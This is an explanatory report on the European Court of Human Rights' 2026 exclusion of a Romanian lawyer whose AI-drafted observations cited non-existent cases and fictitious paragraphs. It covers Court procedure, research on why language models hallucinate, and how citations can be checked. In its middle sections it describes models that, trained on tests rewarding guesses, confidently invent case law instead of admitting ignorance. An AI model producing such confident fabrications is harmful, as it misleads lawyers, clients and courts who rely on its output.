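# The European Court of Human Rights' two-year exclusion of a Romanian lawyer over AI-fabricated citations

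## The exclusion in outline and the court that ordered it

On 13 November 2026 the President of the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg ("the Court") excluded a Romanian lawyer for two years from representing or assisting anyone before it. She had been one of two representatives in a case and had used AI tools to draft her observations, the written arguments that parties file after the Court has notified a state of a complaint. The observations cited judgments that do not exist and contained other errors about the Court's case law. The Chamber dealing with the case, a formation of seven judges, had proposed the exclusion. The Court announced the decision on 18 November.

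Nearly everything the public knows about the affair comes from a two-page press release, the European Court of Human Rights' *Romanian lawyer barred for two years from representing applicants* (2026). The Registry, the Court's staff of lawyers and administrators, wrote it, and it carries the usual notice that it does not bind the Court. Readers can ordinarily check a press release against the judgment it summarises, but here the authoritative text is the President's reasoned decision, which the Court appears not to have published as of early December 2026. Rule 44D of the Rules of Court, which lets the President exclude a lawyer, requires him to inform the lawyer and any government or bar association concerned, but does not require him to publish the decision. A Ukrainian legal weekly's article of 23 November, Закон і Бізнес's *Вигадані ШІ рішення коштували адвокату права виступати в ЄСПЛ*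 (2026), still relied on the press release alone.

The press release does not name the lawyer, the case or the AI tool. In principle, the public can consult what the parties file with the Registry, including observations, unless the judge presiding over the Chamber restricts access. But outsiders cannot request the file without knowing which case it is, so they cannot count the errors or read them in context.

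After the lawyer filed her observations, the Chamber found the errors, and she acknowledged having used AI. The Court then invited her, the Romanian Government, the Romanian National Bar Association and the bar association of Iași, a city in north-eastern Romania, to comment on a possible exclusion. The Iași bar sent no comments. The Chamber then proposed the exclusion, and the President adopted the proposal. The Court has not disclosed when she filed the observations or when the Chamber made its proposal. The French version of the press release, the Court's *Une avocate roumaine interdite pendant deux ans de représenter des requérants* (2026), states more explicitly that the exclusion covers pending applications as well as future ones. The other representative in the case keeps the right to act.

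### The Court and the path of a case

The member states of the Council of Europe, an organisation separate from the European Union, set up the Court in 1959. It hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights ("the Convention"), a 1950 treaty that now binds 46 states and protects about 700 million people. A person, a group of people, a non-governmental organisation or another state can bring a complaint. The respondent is always a state, so nobody can bring a case against a neighbour or an employer. An applicant, the person or organisation bringing the complaint, must first use up the remedies available in the national courts and then apply within a time limit.

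Under the European Court of Human Rights' *Rules of Court* (2025), an applicant starts a case by submitting a form that sets out the facts and the alleged violations and shows that national remedies are exhausted. The applicant encloses copies of the national decisions and may append up to 20 pages if the form doesn't have enough room. At this stage, the applicant can write in an official language of any member state. If the form is incomplete and the applicant has no good explanation, the Court will normally not examine the application.

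A single judge can then reject a plainly hopeless application, and that decision is final. The rest go to a Committee of three judges or a Chamber of seven, and a few of the most important reach the Grand Chamber of seventeen. The Court decided 38,573 applications in 2025, according to its *Statistics 2025*. Single judges rejected 27,488 of them, about seven in ten, and Chambers decided 1,179, or 3%. A case in which a Chamber is reading the applicant's observations has therefore gone further than most applications do.

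If the Court does not reject the application, it notifies the state and invites the government to submit written observations, to which the applicant replies. Most of the legal argument happens in this exchange. The government argues that the complaint is inadmissible or that the state did nothing wrong, and both sides rely on earlier judgments. The Court usually examines admissibility and merits together, in which case the observations should also include any claim for compensation and any settlement proposal. After notice is given, the applicant's side must write in English or French unless the judge presiding over the Chamber allows another language.

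The Chamber can hold a hearing, but in most cases it decides on the written submissions alone. The observations are therefore often the last thing the judges read from an applicant's lawyer before they vote, with no oral argument where a judge could ask about an odd-looking reference. The judges deliberate in secret and decide by majority, and they may not abstain from the final vote.

### Who may represent an applicant

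Rule 36 of the Rules of Court governs representation, and its requirements become stricter as a case advances. Applicants may lodge the application form themselves. Once the Court has notified the state, the applicant "should be represented" unless the president of the Chamber decides otherwise. At a hearing, the applicant "must" be represented unless the president exceptionally allows otherwise. In practice, then, applicants normally have a lawyer from the stage when observations are due.

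The representative must be an advocate who has the right to practise in one Convention state and lives in that state or another Convention state. The president of the Chamber may also approve someone else, who need not be a lawyer. Representatives need an adequate understanding of English or French, although the president can let them use another official language of a member state. The Court has no bar or entrance examination of its own. A Romanian advocate can act for an applicant against Norway or Malta with Romanian qualifications alone, and the Court relies on the national profession to have admitted competent people and to discipline any who are not.

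Former judges and Registry members face extra limits. A former judge may not act in any application lodged while the judge was in office, or in any later application for two years after leaving. In July 2026 the Court also clarified when former Registry members may represent applicants, in its *Revised Practice Direction on the Institution of proceedings* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both sets of limits concern conflicts of interest, not the quality of anyone's work.

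Other parts of Rule 36 let the president of the Chamber reject all or part of a representative's submissions, or make another suitable order, if the submissions are abusive, frivolous, vexatious, misleading or long-winded. In exceptional circumstances the president may also remove a representative from the case, after giving that person a chance to comment, and tell the applicant to find another. Both powers apply only to the individual case, whereas Rule 44D covers every case before the Court and gives the power to a different office-holder.

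### The Chamber, the President and the Registry

The rules distinguish the president of a Chamber, who runs one set of proceedings, from the President of the Court, who heads the whole institution. Only the President of the Court can exclude a lawyer under Rule 44D.

The Court has one judge for each of the 46 states, and at the end of 2025 the judges were divided into five Sections. A Chamber consists of seven judges from one Section. The Section's president and the judge elected for the state concerned always sit, and the other members rotate. The Chamber decides whether a complaint is admissible and whether the state breached the Convention. Because it has to use what the lawyers write, it sees their conduct most closely and is the natural place for an exclusion to start.

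The judges elect the President from among themselves, by secret ballot, for three years. Mattias Guyomar of France has held the office since 30 May 2025, according to the Court's *Presidency of the Court* page. Before joining the Court in 2020, he was a judge at the Conseil d'État, the highest French administrative court. The President directs the Court's work and administration, represents it and presides over the Grand Chamber. He takes no part in cases before ordinary Chambers, except those against the state for which he was elected. Guyomar would therefore consider a Chamber's proposal without having sat in the proceedings, unless the case was against France. The press release contains nothing on how closely he examined the proposal in this case.

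The Registry does most of the Court's work that the public doesn't see. Its lawyers prepare cases for the judges, and its Jurisconsult advises the judges to keep the case law consistent. Its head is the Registrar, Marialena Tsirli. The judges elect the Registrar for five years, and every letter and filing between the Court and the parties passes through the Registrar's office. The Registrar also answers the press, so the public account of a decision taken by the President comes from the Registry.

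### How lawyers cite the Court, and why it matters

The Court needs a Jurisconsult because the Convention's text is short and dates from 1950, and most of its practical meaning lies in what the Court has since held. In the Court's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), two newly elected judges, Juha Lavapuro of Finland and Canòlic Mingorance Cairat of Andorra, each had to pick an important case, and both chose *Tyrer v. the United Kingdom* from 1978. In that judgment the Court called the Convention a living instrument, meaning that judges read it in the light of present-day conditions. Lavapuro credits the doctrine with letting the Court apply an old text to digital privacy, gender identity and climate change. The Convention names none of those subjects, so a lawyer arguing about them has to rely on the Court's judgments.

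The Court does not treat its past judgments as strictly binding, but it departs from them only for good reason. An applicant who can cite a judgment that found a violation on similar facts therefore has a strong case, and the government's lawyers have to show that the cases differ. An invented judgment undermines this process because it presents as settled law something no judge has decided.

The Council of Europe's *Case law of the European Court of Human Rights* (2026) lists recent judgments, and a typical reference to one of them is *M.P. and Others v. Greece*, no. 2068/24, 9 September 2025. The name identifies the applicant and the respondent state. The application number consists of a serial number and the last two digits of a year. The date is that of the judgment. Some lists, including the Council of Europe's, also give the formation, here a Chamber. Because the Court numbers the paragraphs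 of its judgments, a lawyer who relies on a particular passage adds § and the paragraph number. If the Court has joined more than two applications, the reference gives the first number followed by "and 2 others", or however many there are.

The application number is the main identifier of a Strasbourg case. A name alone can be ambiguous, because applicants share surnames and some states lose hundreds of cases. Under the New Zealand Law Foundation's style guide, lawyers cite a Strasbourg judgment missing from the printed reports by its application number and date, and look both up in HUDOC, the Court's public database. According to the Court's note on citation, HUDOC covers all judgments and decisions except the rulings of single judges. Those rulings contain only summary reasons and make poor authorities. A 16-page guide from the Registry explains how to search the database. A lawyer with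 an internet connection can therefore check a reference free of charge.

### Caseload and staff

The Court is short of time. It received 31,800 new applications in 2025, up from 28,800 the year before, and had 53,450 pending at the end of December. It has 46 judges and about 750 Registry staff, or about 42 new applications a year for each staff member, including administrators. Some applications take much more work than others. In its analysis of its 2025 statistics, the Court classed 22,750 of the new applications as single-judge cases, likely to fail at the first sift. The other 9,050 were probable Committee or Chamber cases, in which the Court may have to read observations from both sides.

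The Court's backlog shrank from 60,350 applications to 53,450 in 2025, and the part of it waiting for a Chamber or the Grand Chamber fell by half, to 9,300. By 31 May 2026 the total had risen to 56,800, according to Court figures in the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey tops ECtHR docket with 23,050 pending applications*.

Speaking in Athens on 22 October 2026, three weeks before the exclusion, Tsirli listed the Court's operational challenges as the mass of applications, too little money, and the impact of new technologies such as AI. The Romanian case involved all three. The Chamber counted the considerable time the Court had spent verifying the lawyer's observations and then corresponding about them as harm to the administration of justice.

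## How language models produce case law that does not exist

Strasbourg references follow such a regular form that a chatbot can imitate one without any record of the case. Developers train the language model behind the chatbot on an enormous body of writing until it gives a high probability to the words that actually come next. The model then writes an answer in small pieces, usually a word or part of a word, picking each from the likely continuations of the text so far. The chatbot does not check a list of real cases unless it has a search tool and uses it.

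If a lawyer asks for authority that Romania breached the Convention by leaving a domestic judgment unenforced, the model writes a sentence stating the principle, and the likely continuation is "see" and a case name. A Romanian surname followed by "v. Romania" is very common in that position. The application number, date and paragraph number follow in their usual order. The model gets this pattern right because its training text contains thousands of references in the same form, but the application number may not belong to the named case. No one could work out from the applicants in *M.P. and Others v. Greece* that their application is no. 2068/24. The number has to come from a text that contains it. If the surname is already wrong, the model continues from it and supplies a number, a date and a holding for a case that nobody brought.

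### Facts that appear only once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical account of why language models write plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In their main example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

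Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate of what a language model writes is at least about twice its error rate at sorting valid statements from erroneous ones, less some corrections that are usually small. The sorting task has equal numbers of each, and a statement counts as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. So where true and false statements look alike, the model will write false ones. Misspellings are easy to sort out because spelling has patterns, but an application number with two digits swapped looks just as plausible as the real one.

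The paper estimates how often a model will err on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. It uses Alan Turing's idea that the share of a sample made up of things that occur exactly once approximates the chance that the next thing drawn will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next birthday someone asks about never appeared there. The model can only guess at those, so it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

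The full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples that occur once, E is the number of possible wrong answers, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from real frequencies, and ordinary training keeps it small.

Paragraph numbers suit this analysis because the number of a passage depends on how many paragraphs the drafters wrote before it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the training text holds 100 million statements that attribute a point to a numbered paragraph of a judgment, that 20 million of them occur only once, and that each judgment has 100 paragraphs. Then s is 20%. Subtracting 2/99, or about 2 points, and 1.5 points for the third term leaves 16.5%, the minimum share of paragraph numbers the model will get wrong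 if δ is near zero. If half the statements occurred only once, the minimum would be 46.5%.

The paragraph of *Tyrer* that calls the Convention a living instrument is probably cited often enough in later judgments and textbooks for a model to learn its number, but most paragraphs of most judgments are not. A model can therefore reproduce the name and rough outcome of a real judgment with no basis for the paragraph it cites. Because judgments set out the facts before the legal assessment, an invented number tends to fall about where a reader would expect it. In the Romanian case, the Chamber found citations to fictitious paragraphs of genuine judgments as well as to non-existent cases.

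The theorem is limited to models that have had only the first stage of training. It treats facts as random and unrelated, which fits application numbers better than case names or holdings. It also assumes that the training text contains no mistakes, so real error rates may be higher. The theorem does not show that every AI system must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never do so if it answered from a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know". They also don't blame word-by-word prediction itself, because the bound applies to any method of fitting a model to the distribution of text.

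### Why a model guesses when it could decline

After this first stage, developers train the model further to give useful and accurate answers, and they could then teach it to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. They examined ten prominent benchmarks, which developers use to compare models. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. If a right answer scores one point and everything else scores zero, a model with a 5% chance of naming the right paragraph averages 0.05 points by guessing and zero by declining to answer. A developer who trains for high scores will therefore end up with a model that guesses.

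They propose stating a confidence threshold in the question and setting the penalty for errors to match. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so the same guess, with a 5% chance of being right, loses 8.5 points on average. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge across many fields, already deducts points for wrong guesses.

*Large Legal Fictions* (2024), by Matthew Dahl and colleagues, found that early chatbots tended to answer legal questions even when they could not do so correctly. The study tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 on questions about US federal court cases. When asked whether a given case existed, the models had a recorded refusal rate of zero at all three levels of court. Overall error rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026). Those models are long out of date, but small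 current models still tend to answer rather than decline.

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) used 5,314 passages from US court opinions. Each passage cited a case, and the model had to pick that case's holding from five candidates or answer "none of these". In 1,670 of the questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case. Six chatbot models were tested in October 2026. When no holding was correct, Gemini 3.8 Flash still chose one 38% of the time, GPT-6 Luna 67%, Claude Haiku 5.5 81% and the older GPT-4o-mini 86%. These are low-priced models, run on low reasoning settings and without search, and they were choosing from a list, so the percentages don't estimate how often they would invent a case. They do suggest that when a lawyer asks for an authority that doesn't exist, a model may offer one anyway.

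A cautious model can also decline questions that have a right answer. Demir tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option and write no text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30% of the questions that had no right answer, but declined 26% of those that had one. Gemini wrongly declined only 4%.

### What searching first changes

Many products now search before they answer, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. The program turns the question into a search query, fetches passages from a database or the web, and gives them to the model with the question. The model can then copy a case name and number from those passages instead of reconstructing them. For Strasbourg work, the obvious source would be HUDOC or a commercial database with the same judgments.

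Language models make far fewer unfounded claims when they can search for sources. For *HalluHard* (2026), Fan, Delsad and colleagues held conversations with models on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, starting from 950 deliberately hard questions. They counted a claim as unfounded if its source didn't exist or didn't support it. Averaged over all four fields, Claude Opus 4.5 made unfounded claims about 60% of the time without web search and 30% with it. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) describes a trial by Schwarcz and colleagues in which 127 law students did legal tasks with different tools. Students using a legal research tool that searched before answering produced about as many hallucinations as students without AI. A reasoning model without search improved students' analysis but added hallucinations.

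A search tool helps only if the model uses it. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on Thai statutes and gave them a search tool. With it, the 13 proprietary models invented no sections of law, or almost none. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, still invented 19% of the sections it cited, because it was among the models that rarely or never searched. A search can also find nothing, and Kalai and colleagues note that a model trained on pass-or-fail tests then still has an incentive to guess.

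Retrieval also barely reduces a second error, citing a real case for something it does not say. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2024) reports the first preregistered test of commercial legal research tools, with the questions and method fixed in advance. The LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of queries accurately, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately. According to *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), the main failure was citing a real source that did not support the answer.

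Search engines rank passages by how closely they match the question, and a judgment that found no violation uses much the same vocabulary as one that did. Strasbourg judgments also set out both parties' arguments, and many include dissenting opinions, so a retrieved passage may state a view that the Court rejected. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues more generally that a dissent and a controlling statute do not support the same kind of claim, even when both citations are real.

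*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), by the three Luxembourg researchers, tested two search methods with four models on 317 questions, in English and French, about the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) and a national civil code. With the best combination, a keyword search feeding GPT-5, 20% of the GDPR answers and 8% of the civil code answers contained at least one unsupported claim. The worst rates were 48% and 46%. In a separate set of questions written by hand, the systems did particularly badly on those built on a false premise. A lawyer asks this type of question when seeking cases that support a proposition the Court has rejected.

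Specialist legal products have no clear lead in accuracy over ChatGPT with web search. In July 2025 the testing company Vals AI put 200 US legal research questions to ChatGPT and three legal products for its *VLAIR* study. ChatGPT scored 80% for accuracy, and the legal products scored 78% to 81%. The legal products scored six points higher than ChatGPT for citing relevant and valid sources.

### Error rates in newer models

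Newer models invent far fewer cases than those of 2023, though the improvement has not been steady. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave the same 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 case citations against two US databases. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for a mid-2024 release of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The researchers counted only nonexistent cases and names that did not match the reference, and ignored wrong page numbers and misdescribed holdings, so the true share of bad citations is higher.

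Most tests in languages other than English concern statutes. In *NitiBench+*, the best models almost never invented a Thai provision, even from memory. GLM 5.3 Flash invented 14.9% of its citations, and extra legal training reduced that only to 11.1%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) classified 5,140 citations from 15 models and found that 1.6% pointed to a provision that did not exist, while another 45.2% named a real provision that did not support the claim. GPT-5.4 got 90.3% of its citations right, and the weakest model got 23.1% right.

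Low rates of false citations for statutes may not carry over to case law. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) examined both kinds of citation in essays by older models, including o3 and GPT-4o. A law graduate found that 66.9% of the cited precedents were false, compared with 14.8% of the statutes. A major code has a limited number of articles that lawyers cite constantly, whereas a court adds new judgments every week, and most attract little comment.

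How well the training text covers a law seems to matter more than the language of the question. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) tested three freely accessible models in Arabic and English. The models were almost always right about the GDPR but fabricated most of their citations to Saudi Arabia's data protection law in both languages. This suggests that a model would be more accurate about famous Strasbourg judgments than about a minor one against Romania, whether the lawyer writes in English or Romanian.

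Any such percentage also depends on the database used to check the citations. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (Ovcharov, 2026) checked the same 400 answers about Ukrainian law against two versions of one database. The share of statute citations that looked false was 15% to 21% with the smaller version and 0.1% to 1.1% with the larger one. All 54 citations missing from the smaller version named real articles of law.

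Nobody appears to have published a test of how often models invent Strasbourg judgments or paragraphs within them. Research using the Court's case law has addressed other questions. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) examines how models reason about freedom of expression cases, and *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (2026) covers predicting compensation awards. The American and Japanese figures for case law are therefore the nearest available guide, but they come from legal systems with different citation habits.

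### Why the errors still reach courts

A small error rate per citation adds up over a whole document. If a filing cites 20 cases and each has a 6.57% chance of being false, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false case is 74%. At 1.23% per case, it is 22%. Liu and colleagues also found that newer models put more citations into each document and cite less well-known cases. Other courts had cited the typical case from GPT-3.5 more than 500 times, compared with 105 times for the typical case from one GPT-4o release. Obscure cases take longer to check, and a reader relying on memory is less likely to notice that one does not exist.

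The error rate also depends on the tool. Liu and colleagues chose the models that free ChatGPT accounts used by default at the time, because litigants and many lawyers were likely to rely on them. A user with an older or smaller model, or with search switched off, gets a much higher error rate than the best published results, and nothing in the text shows this. In the Arabic and English test, the made-up provisions came with high stated confidence.

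Paying for a legal database does not remove the risk. Demir reports that in October 2026 a US federal court dealt with filings whose author admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them. Of the 2,203 court matters that one public tracker listed that month, 933 involved a real authority that did not support the point it was cited for.

The European Court of Human Rights has not disclosed whether the Romanian lawyer's tools could search. The non-existent cases suggest that at least some of the text came from a model's memory. The genuine judgments that contradicted her argument could have come from memory or a search.

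## The errors in the observations and how each can be detected

In its press release, the European Court of Human Rights lists three kinds of error in the lawyer's observations. She cited cases that do not exist, fictitious paragraphs in genuine judgments and decisions, and real case law that was irrelevant to her point or plainly contradicted it. The list begins with "included", so the Chamber may have found other kinds too.

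The Court has not published the citations, so this example uses a real judgment. *Morice v. France* (2015) concerned Olivier Morice, a Paris lawyer who acted for the widow of a French judge found dead in Djibouti. In *Le Monde*, he accused two investigating judges of failing to be impartial and fair, and the French courts convicted him of complicity in defamation and fined him €4,000. The Grand Chamber held unanimously that France had breached his freedom of expression under Article 10 of the Convention. The standard reference is *Morice v. France* [GC], no. 29369/10, 23 April 2015, where [GC] stands for Grand Chamber.

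If a lawyer defending another outspoken advocate cites *Morice*, anyone checking the citation needs to establish, in order, that the case exists under that number, that the cited paragraph exists, that the paragraph contains the point claimed, and that the point supports the argument in context.

### Cases that do not exist

An invented case does not support the proposition it is cited for, although the proposition may still be correct. Such a case is hard to notice when reading the observations, because no judge remembers every Strasbourg judgment.

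A search of HUDOC easily shows when a citation's application number belongs to a different case. For example, searching for the number in *Lemercier v. France* [GC], no. 29369/10, 23 April 2015 (a citation invented for illustration) brings up *Morice*, so the citation is wrong. Searching for the name as well helps to show whether the lawyer mixed up two real cases.

A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence of fabrication. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *HUDOC-ECHR FAQ* (2026), the database searches only Grand Chamber and Chamber judgments unless the user ticks other boxes. The default search therefore leaves out Committee judgments and decisions on admissibility, which are marked "(dec.)". In *Morice*, for example, the Grand Chamber relies on *Coutant v. France* (dec.), no. 17155/03, which a user might wrongly think was fabricated after a default search. HUDOC searches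 are also sensitive to punctuation in case titles, so Middle Temple Library's *Quick Guide to HUDOC* suggests searching for one party's name. A number that returns nothing may also belong to a real application that a single judge rejected.

A successful search can still lead to the wrong text, because number 29369/10 belongs to two judgments with opposite results. Before the case reached the Grand Chamber, a Chamber held by a majority that France did not breach Article 10. The Chamber judgment dates from 11 July 2013 and was available only in French, according to the media law blog Inforrm. The first check therefore includes the date and the [GC] marker.

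### Fictitious paragraphs in genuine judgments

A false paragraph number is harder to spot than a false case because the case name is real. A judge who recognises *Morice* has less reason to look it up, and a precise paragraph number suggests that the lawyer has read the passage. Even a specialist who knows what the Court decided in *Morice* probably won't know how many paragraphs the judgment has.

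The reasoning in *Morice v. France* [GC], no. 29369/10, ends at § 188, which deals with interest on late payment. A citation of § 214 (invented for illustration) would therefore refer to a paragraph that doesn't exist, and a reader could detect the error by scrolling to the end of the reasoning.

It is unclear from the press release how the paragraphs were fictitious. The numbers may have run past the end of the judgments, as in this example, or the paragraphs may have existed but not contained the wording the lawyer attributed to them. If she put words in quotation marks, anyone can search HUDOC for the exact phrase. But many judgments exist in only one of the Court's two official languages, so an exact search for English words would find nothing if an honest lawyer had translated the passage from French.

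A cited paragraph can also be real but come from the other judgment in the same case. Paragraph 76 of the Grand Chamber's judgment in *Morice* explains how to test whether a judge is objectively impartial. Morice's own lawyers cited paragraph 76 of the earlier Chamber judgment for a different point, the heavy press coverage of the case. A lawyer who cites the right paragraph but misdates the judgment will seem to have invented the paragraph's content.

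### Real case law that does not support the argument

A misused authority can have the correct name, number, date and paragraph, so the first two checks may not detect the error. An irrelevant case makes a disputed point look settled and wastes the reader's time. A case that contradicts the argument does more damage to the client because the government's lawyers can cite it in reply.

The third check requires reading the cited paragraph, because it may be on the right subject without supporting the claim. As an invented example, suppose the observations cite *Morice*, § 134, for the proposition that national courts may never punish a lawyer for criticising a judge in public. In § 134 the Court recognises a lawyer's right to comment publicly on the administration of justice, but only within certain bounds. In § 139 it rules out insults, and grave remarks that have no sound factual basis.

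A citation can pass that check and fail the fourth. In an invented example, the observations state that, according to the Court, lawyers should have the same freedom of expression as journalists in sensitive cases, and cite *Morice*, § 116. That paragraph exists and contains almost exactly that statement, but the Court is only reporting an argument made by the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe, which had permission to comment on the case. In § 148 the Court names the organisation and rejects its argument, reasoning that lawyers take part in the proceedings, whereas journalists inform the public about them from outside.

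Strasbourg judgments contain many passages that summarise arguments or earlier rulings. The part of *Morice* on freedom of expression has 86 paragraphs, and 30 of them set out the earlier Chamber's reasoning or the arguments of the parties and the bar associations. The Court's own assessment begins at § 124. A government lawyer could make the same mistake in the government's favour by citing § 95 as the Court's finding. That paragraph records the Chamber's view that Morice had gone too far, and the Grand Chamber reached the opposite conclusion.

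Context also includes the Court's later decisions. HUDOC has a search field that finds later judgments citing a given case, although for judgments since 2007 it does not cover those the Court ranks as least important. The formation that decided the case matters too. The Court's *Note expliquant la manière de citer la jurisprudence de la Cour* (2022) advises against citing three-judge committee cases as precedents on questions of principle, because committees only apply settled case law. A committee judgment cited for a new principle therefore carries little weight, even though the case is real.

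In some filings, misused authorities outnumber invented ones. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions about AI errors, sorts the errors into fabricated, falsely quoted and misrepresented authorities. For *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, it lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. For an Austrian case of November 2025, it lists one fabricated authority and four misrepresented ones, so checking only whether each authority existed would have missed most of the problems in that filing.

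### What software can check

Software can do the first check well because the necessary facts already exist as data. *About the Project*, the documentation of a website for searching Strasbourg judgments, lists the fields in its dataset, which include the HUDOC identifier, application number, case name and date. A program can compare each citation with those fields and flag any mismatch, provided its data include decisions as well as judgments. Charlotin has built an automated reference checker called PelAIkan.

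A program can also do the second check, by finding the last numbered paragraph of a judgment and searching the text for a quotation. HUDOC lists a European Case-Law Identifier for its cases, a standard code that courts across Europe use. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Case names and citations* explains that the code allows automatic links to a decision and to the relevant paragraph.

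For the third check, software can save time by fetching the paragraph and putting it next to the claim, but someone still has to compare the two. The search site's *How this case-law search works* warns that a search may return the Court's reasoning where the user expected its conclusion, and tells users to read the neighbouring paragraphs and verify the case on HUDOC. A language model could also make the comparison, but commercial legal research tools have themselves cited real sources for claims those sources do not support, so a model's approval doesn't prove that the paragraph supports the claim.

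The fourth check needs a reader who knows some law. A program could flag any cited paragraph under a heading such as "The parties' arguments", which would catch the mistake about § 116. It would not catch a case that the Court has since narrowed, or one whose facts differ materially from the applicant's. A judge may do this check better than any database, because someone who knows *Morice* well would notice at once that a lawyer had cited it for the opposite of what the Court held.

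### "Inaccuracies" or a pattern

The lawyer described her mistakes as "inaccuracies" and "citation errors", but the Chamber found a pattern of numerous, repeated and substantive errors rather than isolated slips in citation.

*Morice* appears to contain a citation error. In § 111 of the text as issued in 2015, the decision in *Floquet and Esménard v. France*, no. 29064/08, is dated 10 January 2002. The 08 in the number stands for 2008, so the Court cannot have decided the application in 2002. The year should presumably be 2012. The mistake is harmless because the number still leads to a real decision on the subject under discussion. The legal technology publication ComplexDiscovery also distinguishes a mistyped year in a real citation from a citation to a case that doesn't exist or that never laid down the rule it is cited for. All three kinds of error in the press release belong to the second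 group, and correcting a digit would not fix them.

The lawyer also admitted that she had not sufficiently checked all the case law she cited. The Chamber called this an understatement and concluded that she had not checked certain references at all. As far as the press release shows, the Chamber had no direct evidence of this. It inferred it from the errors, because many were repetitive and a cursory check of HUDOC would easily have exposed them.

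The inference that nobody checked the citations is strong for invented cases and impossible paragraph numbers, because even a quick look would have revealed those mistakes. It is weaker for misused authorities, because a lawyer could confirm on HUDOC that the cases exist and then fail to read them. The Chamber's wording allows for this, since it refers to "many" of the errors and to "certain" references. The meaning of "repetitive" is less clear. The lawyer may have cited the same invented case several times or made the same type of mistake with different cases, but either way she had more than one chance to notice.

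The English and French press releases describe the scale of the problem differently. In English the observations "contained numerous errors", while in French they were *remplies d'erreurs* (full of errors), which is stronger. The English is stronger on the Chamber's main finding, because the French sentence refers to *erreurs substantielles répétées* (repeated substantive errors) with no equivalent of "pattern" or "numerous". Both versions describe the errors as repeated, substantive and not isolated, which is the safest account of the finding until the European Court of Human Rights publishes the decision. The lawyer's own phrase also differs, appearing as "citation errors" in English and *citations fautives* (faulty citations) in French. Both versions put it in quotation marks, so at least one of the quotations is a translation.

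Some press coverage was closer to her description than to the Chamber's. The summary line of *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use* (So, 2026) refers to a submission "riddled with inaccuracies and citation mistakes". Закон і Бізнес reported both her words and the Chamber's rejection of them.

The Court has not disclosed how many errors or citations the observations contained, how the errors divided among the three kinds, or which cases the lawyer cited. Without knowing what proportion of the citations were wrong, it is hard to judge whether she checked most of them or almost none.

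It is also unclear who first noticed the errors. The press release attributes the finding to the Chamber, but the first to notice could have been a Registry lawyer preparing the file, one of the judges, or the Romanian Government's lawyers during the ordinary exchange of arguments. If it was the Registry or a judge, the Government's lawyers may have missed the errors despite having strong reason to look for them.

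## The lawyer's duty to check AI-generated text

The Chamber considered that the lawyer should have removed the false citations before filing, regardless of who noticed them first. According to the European Court of Human Rights, the Chamber began with two general standards. A lawyer must act as a reasonably competent professional and, before the Court, must show "a high level of professional prudence". From these the Chamber derived a more specific duty to check all the AI-generated case-law references and arguments, independently and carefully, against an authoritative source such as HUDOC before filing.

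"All" rules out spot checks, and "independently" presumably rules out asking the chatbot to confirm its own citations. The English wording leaves it slightly unclear whether "all" covers the arguments too, but the European Court of Human Rights' French text has *tous les arguments* (all the arguments). Lawyers must therefore check the arguments as well as confirm that every cited case exists.

The Chamber did not fault the lawyer for using AI. The headline of the press release refers to "unverified AI-generated citations", and nothing in the text suggests that she should have drafted the observations without AI or told the Court in advance that she was using it. Similarly, Morgan Lewis' *The risks of hallucinations and misuse of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that no French rule prohibits AI in legal argument, although an administrative court in Grenoble has called generative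 AI "totally unsuitable" for drafting a claim. In England, the High Court had already told lawyers in its 2025 *Ayinde* judgment to check AI research against authoritative sources.

### Romanian law

The Chamber derived the duty from Romania's Law no. 51/1995 on the organisation and practice of the legal profession, from the rules governing the profession and from the Court's own case law. The press release gives no article numbers, so the provisions below are the likely ones. Article 10(1) of the law, as given in Hamangiu's *Legislația profesiei de avocat* (2024), makes the bars responsible for their members' competence and discipline, and Article 11 imposes professional secrecy.

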